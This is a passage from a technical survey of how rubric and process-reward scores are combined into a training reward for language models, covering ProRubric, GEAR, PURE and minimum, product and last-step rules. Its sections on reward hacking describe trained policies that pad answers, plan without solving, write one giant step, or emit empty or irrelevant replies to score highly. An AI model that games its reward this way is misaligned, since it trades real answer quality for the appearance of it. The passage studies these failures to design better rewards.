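ProRubric sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of the task. For each criterion, let q_i be 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not. For a penalty criterion, complying means avoiding the fault. The score of group k is

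g_k = the product of all q_i in group k

so it is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds. The group's weight W_k is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs, and the reward is

R = (W_1·g_1 + … + W_K·g_K) / (W_1 + … + W_K)

If the policy satisfies the criteria independently of one another, the price of criterion i becomes

∂E[R]/∂p_i = (W_k / total weight) × the product of the other p_j in group k

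One training prompt came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria had a total weight of 233, of which 59 belonged to the group for recognizing an emergency. Suppose that this group contained five equally weighted criteria. Under the weighted sum, satisfying any one of them would add 0.051 to the reward. Under ProRubric, it would add an average of 0.016 if the policy satisfied each of the other four half the time, and 0.166 if it satisfied each of them 90% of the time. Under ProRubric, the policy therefore gains little from satisfying an easy criterion in a group it usually fails, but a lot from satisfying the last unmet criterion in a group.

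The product is an idealization of how the judge scores an answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group of criteria in advance as a short paragraph, and the training judge gives each paragraph a single verdict instead of scoring the criteria separately and multiplying. Each paragraph also contains a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. ProRubric therefore changes the wording of the rubric as well as the aggregation rule, and separating the two effects requires controls.

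### The controls

The researchers trained the 4B model with each variant in the table below. The KL penalty of strength β discourages the policy from moving away from the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria grouped with AND | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
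| Same criteria scored as one list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
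| Weighted sum, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

The AND variant tests aggregation most cleanly because it keeps every criterion word for word. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7. On the 8B model, grouping with AND recovered 11.4 points and ProRubric recovered 16.3.

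Strictness does not explain the improvement, because appropriateness is almost the same in the partial-credit variant, where the judge gives each group one of four grades instead of an all-or-nothing verdict. The researchers therefore do not claim that a hard AND is the better rule. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns a separate reward. When the whole rubric was a single group, all eight responses to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of cases. This makes every GRPO advantage zero in those cases, which weakens the training signal.

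Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria a weight of zero, and turned criteria that required needless tests into penalties. The policy could still earn credit for each remaining criterion separately.

The evidence on length is less clear. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so cutting answers short is not a remedy. However, those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and every trained model in the table that scored above 40 averaged fewer than 5,000 characters. In a separate test, the ProRubric and weighted-sum models both answered within 2,048 tokens, and a blind judge preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of decided pairs.

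The researchers conclude that a KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. This is nearly true for the weighted sum, whose coverage at β = 0.04 is only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. With the same penalty, ProRubric matches the weighted sum's coverage and scores 4.3 points higher on appropriateness. ProRubric with β = 0.01 also looks like a useful compromise, scoring 3.9 points higher than the untrained model on coverage and 6.1 points lower on appropriateness.

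Without a KL penalty, a model trained with ProRubric still scores 17.3 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying others, and extra material earns reward. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave most of the coverage criteria unmet.

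Ordinary fine-tuning avoided the trade-off in medicine. The researchers fine-tuned the 4B model on RubricHub's published responses, each the highest-scoring of six samples under a rubric. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on HealthBench coverage. Picking the best of a few samples gives a model much less opportunity to exploit the rubric score than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of that difference, because the 4B model did not write the responses it was trained on.

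### Results outside medicine

The researchers compared domains using four general criteria: whether the response addresses the main request first, fits the user's context, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns of numbers show how training changed the score on these criteria, and the last two show how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the weighted-sum reward.

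| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine is the only domain where naming an item earns much reward, and it has the largest loss. Science criteria often require a derivation, so naming an item earns nothing there, but correct material that no criterion requires still earns reward. Writing does not fit this explanation, because added substance earns almost as much there as in medicine, yet the answers improved even under the plain sum. The researchers do not resolve this, and they note that the science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the effects of the task and the rubric are hard to separate.

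Whether longer science answers are worse depends partly on the judge. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the model trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the research literature, ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum (for the 4B model, 61.1 against 62.9).

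### Credit without its prerequisite

Criteria can also depend on one another. An answer should not get full credit for its use of evidence if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that a plain sum ignores such conditions, and they call the resulting errors false credit propagation. This differs from compensation, where the points an answer deserves for a hydration reminder can make up for a bad triage decision. In false credit propagation, the answer should not have received the points at all.

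Their remedy, GEAR, draws a graph for each rubric that links criteria to their prerequisites. If p_i is the judge's score for a criterion, the adjusted score is

a_i = p_i × the product, over its prerequisites j, of (a_j + (1 − a_j)·λ)

λ is the share of a criterion's credit that remains when its prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion does not apply without the prerequisite. If evidence use scores 0.9 but factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32. GEAR then takes the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

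Lv and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over both models and the medical, writing and legal benchmarks, the plain sum scored 66.5 and GEAR 73.3. A hard gate, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, did worse than the plain sum on both models, probably because a single mistaken verdict can remove credit the answer deserved. GEAR with randomly rewired links also scored slightly below the plain sum on the medical benchmark, so the improvement depends on having the right links. These benchmarks also use rubrics, so they don't measure the same thing as the separate physician criteria. But in a blind human evaluation, people preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of non-tied pairs.

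### Missing criteria or a faulty rule

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal earlier and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, using a weighted sum as the reward. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, a panel of three leading models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

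Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to rubrics that leave out important failures. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and prohibition criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. They call this evidence correlational. Because they used the same aggregation rule throughout, their experiments cannot show whether another rule would have prevented the decline.

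The two explanations make different predictions. If missing criteria were the whole problem, adding the missing one would help, but regrouping the existing criteria would not. If the sum were the whole problem, regrouping would help, but the policy could make up for failing a new criterion by satisfying others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes both changes. In one experiment, the researchers added a criterion to every rubric requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The table shows appropriateness for the 4B medical model.

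| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum recovers 8.2 points, about as much as grouping the original criteria with AND (8.9). Using ProRubric and the extra criterion together recovers 17.1 points, close to the sum of their separate gains (19.0). Both explanations are therefore partly right in medicine.

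The extra criterion had some advantages in this comparison. Its requirements are nearly the same as those of the physician criteria used in the evaluation, and it weighs as much as an average ProRubric group. In a rubric with four groups, it would make up a fifth of the reward, far more than an ordinary criterion. It also mostly penalizes added material. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 81.7% after the researchers added rubric terms, but only 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence.

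To separate the effects of wording and aggregation, Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it while keeping the plain sum. This raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR, using the same prerequisites, reached 73.3, so better wording accounted for a little over half of GEAR's improvement over the original plain sum. GEAR cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

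In science, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that grouping the original criteria, scoring them as one list, and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites, recovered 7.5. The researchers suggest that the judge struggles to check several demanding criteria in one verdict. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that 36.0% of the criteria judges wrongly credited had several parts, only some of which the response satisfied. Grouping criteria creates more of these multi-part judgments.

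Changing the sum does not always help. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that minimum and veto rules gave lower benchmark averages than fixed weighted sums for all three models trained. The paper's own method keeps the sum but moves weight during training towards criteria that good responses still fail. It multiplies each weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P is how far those responses already satisfy the criterion, so a criterion at 90% gets a factor of 0.01 and one at 40% gets 0.36. This beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. Adjusting the weights as the policy learns may therefore work where a single reweighting fails, although the paper did not measure appropriateness on the separate physician criteria.

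Developers can also keep the weighted sum and make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives some support for focusing on the criteria, because it found that neither different weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved rubric evaluation when the criteria and verdicts were fixed. That experiment scored responses without training a policy on the scores, so it did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit one rule more than another.

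## The minimum and its softened forms

Under the minimum, good segments can't make up for a bad one. But the whole reward then depends on a single judgment, which may be wrong, and a high reward becomes harder to earn as the output gets longer.

### What the minimum pays for

In the running example, answer A has 19 segments at 0.9 and one harmful segment at 0.1. Raising the 19 good segments to a perfect 1.0 leaves A's minimum at 0.1, while rewriting the harmful segment to score 0.8 raises the minimum to 0.8. Repairing the lowest segment raises the minimum only as far as the next-lowest score. If A had another bad segment at 0.2, fixing the first one completely would raise the minimum by only 0.1, and if both scored 0.1, fixing just one wouldn't raise it at all.

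Further failures don't lower the reward if they are no worse than the first. Once A contains its harmful segment, the other 19 segments could also fall to 0.1 without changing the reward. An answer with twenty invented citations gets the same reward as an answer with one if the judge gives each invented citation the same score.

This weakens training when failures are common. Suppose that an output has 50 segments, that each fails independently 5% of the time, and that the judge gives only 0 or 1. In 53% of GRPO groups of eight, every output then contains a failure and scores 0. The policy learns nothing from such a group, even if one output has a single failure and another has six. The mean would rank the output with one failure higher.

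Taking the minimum makes padding useless, because an added segment can lower the score but never raise it. Splitting good steps into smaller ones does not help either.

### False alarms and length

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of sound segments, and that these errors are independent. A clean output of n segments then contains at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.99^n

A similar problem arises with graded scores. If every segment has a true quality of 0.8 and the judge adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of n scores tends to fall as n grows, even though quality stays the same.

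| Segments | Clean outputs with a false alarm | Expected minimum with graded noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.53 |

To flag no more than 5% of clean outputs, the judge can wrongly fail only about one sound segment in 1,000 if outputs have 50 segments, and about one in 4,000 if they have 200. When the judge gives noisy graded scores, a ten-segment answer whose segments are all worth 0.7 has an expected minimum score of 0.55, so it tends to score higher than the better 200-segment answer.

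If a judge's errors cluster in a few outputs, the rule flags fewer clean outputs than the formula predicts. But real judges can err far more often than 1% of the time. *LUCID* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts on reasoning steps with the true labels. The share of steps that GPT-5-mini marked correct was 7 to 10 percentage points too low for steps of up to 200 characters, 30 points too low for longer steps, and 44 points too low for restatements in the last fifth of a solution. Even at a 7% false-alarm rate, the rule would flag just over half of clean ten-step solutions. With a judge like this, a harmless closing summary could easily set the minimum.

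In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length in 14 subject areas. One of their models scored each step, and they took the minimum as the solution's score. Another wrote out a check of each step and stopped at the first error. As the number of steps grew, both became worse at recognizing correct solutions relative to models that judged the whole solution. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the model that stopped at the first error but only −0.06 for the one that used the minimum. This comparison therefore gives little evidence that taking the minimum itself penalizes long solutions. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of the model that stopped at the first error to its training data, which contained too few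 long solutions.

The minimum can also penalise a solution for a mistake it later corrects, even when the judge is correct. In ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions with human labels for each step, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Some of these solutions include a correction, but it doesn't raise the minimum because the wrong step is still in the text.

### The incentive to write less

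Let p_i be the probability that segment i passes the judge. If scores are 0 or 1 and the verdicts are independent, the expected minimum is

E[R] = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Adding a segment multiplies the expected reward by that segment's chance of passing, which is at most 1. An extra segment can therefore never raise the expected reward, however useful it is.

An output with fifty segments that each pass 99% of the time has an expected reward of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for ten such segments and 0.99 for one. The policy can therefore gain by writing fewer segments, and it can also gain by making them safer. Replacing a useful statement that passes 80% of the time with a vague one that passes 99% of the time raises the expected reward by 24%. An output with no segments has no lowest score, so the developer must decide what reward to give it. Programming languages usually treat a logical AND over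 an empty list as true, which would give an empty output the full reward.

The shrinking answers that Wang and colleagues saw when they trained MiMo-7B with an all-or-nothing reward fit this calculation. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, got a different result with a similar reward. They gave a response 1 if a judge found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. Training cut the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a continuous factuality score. On short questions, the trained Qwen3-8B replied "I don't know" more often.

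Several parts of the setup probably limited the incentive to write less. The judge compared the whole response with the documents in one pass, so each added claim did not bring its own chance of a false alarm. It checked only for contradictions, so claims the documents did not mention could pass. The researchers also used a KL penalty and stopped training if any general benchmark dropped by more than 10%. The results show that an all-or-nothing reward does not always make answers shorter, but they do not show how it would behave without those limits.

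### Two ways to soften the minimum

A developer can move gradually from the mean to the minimum by giving low scores more weight. The exponentially weighted mean does this in two steps. It first gives each segment a weight

v_i = exp(−s_i/T) / (exp(−s_1/T) + … + exp(−s_n/T))

and then takes the weighted mean

R = v_1·s_1 + … + v_n·s_n

When the temperature T is very large, the weights are nearly equal and R is close to the mean. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and R becomes the minimum.

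The other method averages only the m lowest segment scores. Setting m to one gives the minimum, and including every segment gives the ordinary mean. Expected shortfall, a measure of risk in finance, is based on the same idea.

Answer B scores 0.80 at every setting, because all its segments are equal. The table shows what happens to answer A.

| Rule | Share of weight on A's harmful segment | Total for A | Higher |
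|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 0.86 | A |
| Exponential weights, T = 1 | 10% | 0.82 | A |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.5 | 21% | 0.73 | B |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.2 | 74% | 0.31 | B |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.1 | 99% | 0.11 | B |
| Worst half (10 segments) | 10% | 0.82 | A |
| Worst quarter (5 segments) | 20% | 0.74 | B |
| Worst tenth (2 segments) | 50% | 0.50 | B |
| Minimum | 100% | 0.10 | B |

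B moves ahead when T falls below about 0.8, or when the rule keeps fewer than eight segments.

Softening also limits the effect of noise. In the earlier example of segments worth 0.8, the expected minimum keeps falling as the output gets longer. The expected total levels off at about 0.70 with the soft minimum at T = 0.1, and at about 0.62 with the average of the worst tenth.

Averaging only the worst tenth of the segments still allows some dilution. In an output of 200 segments, the worst tenth contains 20, so one harmful segment that scores 0.1 among segments that score 0.9 lowers the total by only 0.04. Using a fixed number of segments, such as the worst three, avoids this, but the total again tends to fall as outputs get longer. Exponential weights dilute severe failures much less than small ones. With T = 0.1, it takes about 3,000 good segments to halve the weight of a segment that scores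 0.8 below them, but only about seven to halve the weight of one that scores 0.2 below them.

Exponential weights have a less obvious defect. The marginal effect of a segment is

∂R/∂s_i = v_i·(1 + (R − s_i)/T)

Raising a segment's score lowers the total if that score is already more than T above the total. At T = 0.2, raising A's 19 good segments from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers its total from 0.31 to 0.26, because it shifts weight onto the harmful segment. The worst-fraction average never falls when a score rises, and neither does −T·log of the average of exp(−s_i/T), which also moves from the mean to the minimum as T falls.

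### PURE

The best-known training experiment with the minimum is PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Stop Summation*. Reinforcement learning usually gives each step a return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, sometimes with later rewards discounted. PURE replaces the sum with a minimum. If r_t is the PRM's reward for step t and step w is the worst one, the return of step t is

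G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps before the worst step share its low return because they led to it. The steps after it get zero because they cannot change the minimum. Suppose the third step of a four-step solution is wrong and gets the lowest reward, which can be negative with the PRM in PURE. The first three steps then share that low return, and the fourth gets zero.

| Step | PRM reward | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
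|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When rewards are summed, even the wrong step has a positive return, and the first step has the highest return partly because more steps follow it. The minimum stays within the range of a single reward, however many steps there are.

To implement this, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's reward by its exponential weight v_i, computed from r_i instead of s_i, and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. The code still adds up future rewards, but at a temperature of 0.1 the wrong step in the example keeps almost all of its −0.5 and the other rewards shrink to nearly zero, so the sums match the last column.

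They made their PRM by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual reasoning steps. They then trained three policies on about 8,000 maths problems, each with a different reward. The first reward came only from the PRM and needed no answers. The second, the verifiable reward, was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The third combined the two, but had answers available for only a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, using each run's best saved checkpoint.

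| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| PRM with minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Verifiable answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM with minimum, plus answers for a tenth | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum in place of the minimum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward included some answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30, well below the base model's. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The runs that used the PRM reached the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark in about 30% as many steps as training with the verifiable reward.

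The comparison between the sum and the minimum is clear, but some of the smaller differences are less certain. The PRM's published average is 49.3, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3, which would put it level with verifiable answers on that model. Adding answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other two policies, adding the answers gained 2 and 3 points. The scores also come from the best checkpoints, so they don't reflect what happened later in training. With the PRM alone, the policy began to hack the reward at step 270, and the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

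On Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of 0.1 gave an average score of 45.6, compared with 42.8 for both 0.01 and 1. This suggests that a slightly softened minimum may work better than a nearly exact one, but the differences partly reflect a few problems on small benchmarks.

### Three hacks and their causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which policies raised the PRM's reward without solving problems.

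In the first hack, the policy planned a solution but never carried it out. One model, asked to add three trigonometric terms, wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything. The PRM gave planning steps high rewards, which accumulated under the sum. In a training example with three planning steps followed by a flawed solution, the sum made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. The minimum made every step less likely, most of all the first wrong one. The aggregation rule was therefore a direct cause of this hack. The minimum does not remove it entirely, though, because a response that contains only sound planning still has a high minimum.

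The second hack was to write the whole solution as one giant step. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the baseline that penalized extra steps, and they averaged it over tokens instead of steps. Rahman and colleagues saw the same hack without the minimum, when the reward was the share of correct steps, because a one-step solution gets the full reward if that step is correct. The minimum adds another incentive, because a single step gives the judge only one chance to find a fault.

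In the third kind of reward hacking, the policy wrote something irrelevant, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without seeing what follows, so it gave these replies high rewards even though no solution followed. The PRM causes this error, but taking the minimum doesn't correct it because the minimum has no term for completeness. All the runs that relied on the PRM alone eventually ran into reward hacking, most often of this kind. A verifiable reward helps because an empty reply cannot contain the correct answer.

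Training can still collapse when answers are verifiable. In a run that combined verifiable answers with doubled PRM rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the correct answer, and accuracy collapsed within five training steps.

### Later tests

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared the minimum with the mean while keeping everything else the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions without using the answers. A medical PRM scored each reasoning step from 0 to 1, and the minimum or mean of those scores served as the reward for the whole response. Training with the minimum raised accuracy 8.5 points above the untrained model's, and the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. Training with the mean left accuracy 0.9 points below the untrained model's, although the reward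 came close to its maximum of 1.0.

This supports PURE's result in another subject and with a simpler use of the minimum, although the comparison covers only one model and one dataset. Because the PRM does not check whether a response ends in an answer, Fan, Pu and colleagues also had to set the reward to zero when they could not extract one. The accuracy figures come from the training questions, but a model trained this way on one dataset also improved on three others, by 1.1 to 9.4 points.

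In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues found PURE much less stable. They used its code and softened minimum with their own PRMs, running each combination three times. With a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began hacking the reward in fewer than 50 steps. Adding verifiable answers for a tenth of the problems neither reliably improved accuracy nor delayed the hacking, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy began hacking earlier with them than without.

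Besides using a different PRM, Gadetsky and colleagues used twice PURE's learning rate in the runs without verifiable answers, which could have made hacking start sooner. They also did not test the sum, so their results do not contradict PURE's finding that the minimum is more stable than the sum. The results do show that the minimum can fail almost as early as the sum did in PURE.

The PRM's training labels made a large difference. With the human-labelled PRM, the policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which received a reward of about 0.65. Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM on the same solutions but replaced the human labels with a language model's estimates of where the first error occurred. With this PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed all 532 training steps without any sign of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B started hacking after about 100 training steps by writing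 a correct first step of a solution and stopping. When asked to solve an equation with an absolute value, it split the equation into two cases, then stopped, and received a reward of 0.99.

To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with the supervised method, using labels from the unsupervised method. The empty replies disappeared, but Qwen2.5-7B began writing full solutions as a single long step. This happened with PURE's token-level baseline, so switching to that baseline does not always prevent the hack. All these runs used the same aggregation rule, and the labels determined which of the rule's weaknesses the policy exploited.

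The minimum may suit rubrics less well, as Huang and colleagues' results suggest, because criteria often describe separate merits. An answer can miss one criterion and still be good, whereas one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

The choice of rule also seems to matter less when developers only select among finished solutions, where the policy cannot adapt to the rule. Lee and colleagues found marginal differences between the minimum, the mean, the product and the last step's score, with the minimum slightly ahead overall. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the last step's score did better than the minimum when the PRM was trained on estimated chances of success.

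## Product, geometric mean, last step and maximum

Like the minimum, the product is low if any step scores very badly, but it also falls with every extra step that scores below 1. The geometric mean corrects for the number of steps. The last-step rule and the maximum each use only one step's score.

### The product

The product is a natural choice when the scores are probabilities. If s_i is the probability that step i is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If the judge instead scores each step in isolation, the steps must be independent for this to hold. Gadetsky and colleagues' PRMs treat the product of the step scores as the probability that a solution contains no error.

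Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and forty have a product of 0.13. The forty-step solution would need about 0.987 on every step to match the ten-step one. Its lower score is reasonable if 0.95 means that one such step in twenty is wrong, because a longer solution then has more chances to fail. But a judge may give sound steps 0.95 because it is rarely certain, and the product then penalizes length itself. A ten-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.3 and nine steps at 0.95 has a product of 0.19, which is still higher than the product for forty sound steps.

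The product also doesn't show which steps caused a low score. A score of 0.13 can come from forty slightly uncertain steps or from one step that is probably wrong.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early study of PRMs trained on human labels, compared the product and the minimum as ways to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The product did slightly better, but according to the paper, it has a small bias against solutions with more steps.

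### The geometric mean

Taking the nth root of the product removes the penalty for length, so forty steps that each score 0.95 have a total score of 0.95. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the scores and converting the result back to the original scale. Good steps can therefore still make up for a bad one, and padding again raises the total whenever the added step scores above it.

In the running example, A's 19 good segments outweigh its harmful one under the geometric mean, as they do under the product. With 17 or fewer good segments, A would lose to B. Dilution still happens, but more slowly than under the mean. An output with one segment at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9 needs 39 segments to reach a threshold of 0.85, compared with 16 under the mean.

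The logarithm also makes small differences between very low scores important. If the judge gave A's harmful segment 0.08 instead of 0.1, B would win, although both scores indicate that the segment is bad. Developers often add a small constant to every score so that a single zero doesn't cancel the effect of all the others. The size of that constant then determines how much a zero lowers the total.

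*Grounding the Score* also uses a geometric mean to measure how well an image supports a solution's claims about it. It adds 0.000001 to each claim's support score and describes the result as sensitive to any single failure. By this formula, if all the other claims have full support, one unsupported claim gives a mean of 0.06 among five claims, 0.50 among 20 and 0.71 among 40. The method uses this mean to reduce the rewards of steps that rely on the image. With its default settings, those steps keep about 1%, 50% and 89% of their rewards in the three cases, so one unsupported claim can have little effect in a long list of supported ones.

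### The last step

Using only the last step's score makes sense when each score predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. Many PRMs learn such predictions from automatic labels. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Monte Carlo estimation produces these labels. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes an estimate of the step's correctness.

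Suppose that a PRM gives these predictions for two solutions to the same problem:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution X | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Solution Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

X starts with an unpromising approach that turns out to work. By the end, it has a 95% chance of being right, compared with 60% for Y. The product and the minimum still rank Y higher because they include X's low early score, even though later steps have resolved that doubt.

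The experiments support this distinction. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last-step rule did not do very well with PRMs trained on human step labels but worked much better with PRMs trained on automatic ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the last-step rule likewise had an advantage only with Monte Carlo labels. The product and the minimum did better when people or a language-model judge had labelled the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the last-step rule to select among up to 128 solutions.

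Errors in the automatic labels probably contribute to this pattern. Ding and colleagues found that the completing model often fails on hard problems even when it starts from sound steps, which makes those steps look wrong. It can also repair a mistake and reach the right answer, which makes a wrong step look sound. Both problems largely disappear at the last step because the answer is already written. The product and the minimum still depend on the less reliable labels for earlier steps.

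The last-step rule hides faulty reasoning that ends in a correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tested how often PRMs could find the error in such solutions. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found it in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained from the same base model on human labels.

Other rules can behave like the last-step rule without the developer intending it. In four of the public PRMs the same study examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum rule returns the final step's score, and the final step lowers the product more than any other step does.

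The last score may also fail to reflect an earlier mistake. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, describe a solution that computes the first terms of a sequence as 1, 3, 7 and 15, guesses the formula 2n − 1, and then "proves" it by induction. An ordinary PRM, which scores each step without access to later steps, gave the five steps 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. None of the rules covered here could reject the solution from those scores.

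Zhang and colleagues' own PRM, BiPRM, also reads the steps in reverse order. It scored them 1.00, 0.31, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.17. With these scores, the last-step rule gives 0.17, the geometric mean 0.18 and the product 0.0002. The maximum still gives 1.00 because the first step is correct.

### The maximum

Many wrong solutions begin with a correct step, so the maximum often fails to distinguish them from right ones. It also favors segments the judge has overrated. Suppose every segment has a true quality of 0.5 and the judge adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected maximum is 0.65 for ten segments and 0.77 for 200. A long, mediocre answer can therefore outscore a short answer that is truly worth 0.7. A policy trained on the maximum can also write one excellent segment and neglect the rest.

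The maximum can suit a task in which one good part is enough, such as listing possible product names when the user needs only one. It does not suit a mathematical solution, because a correct first step does not make up for a later error.

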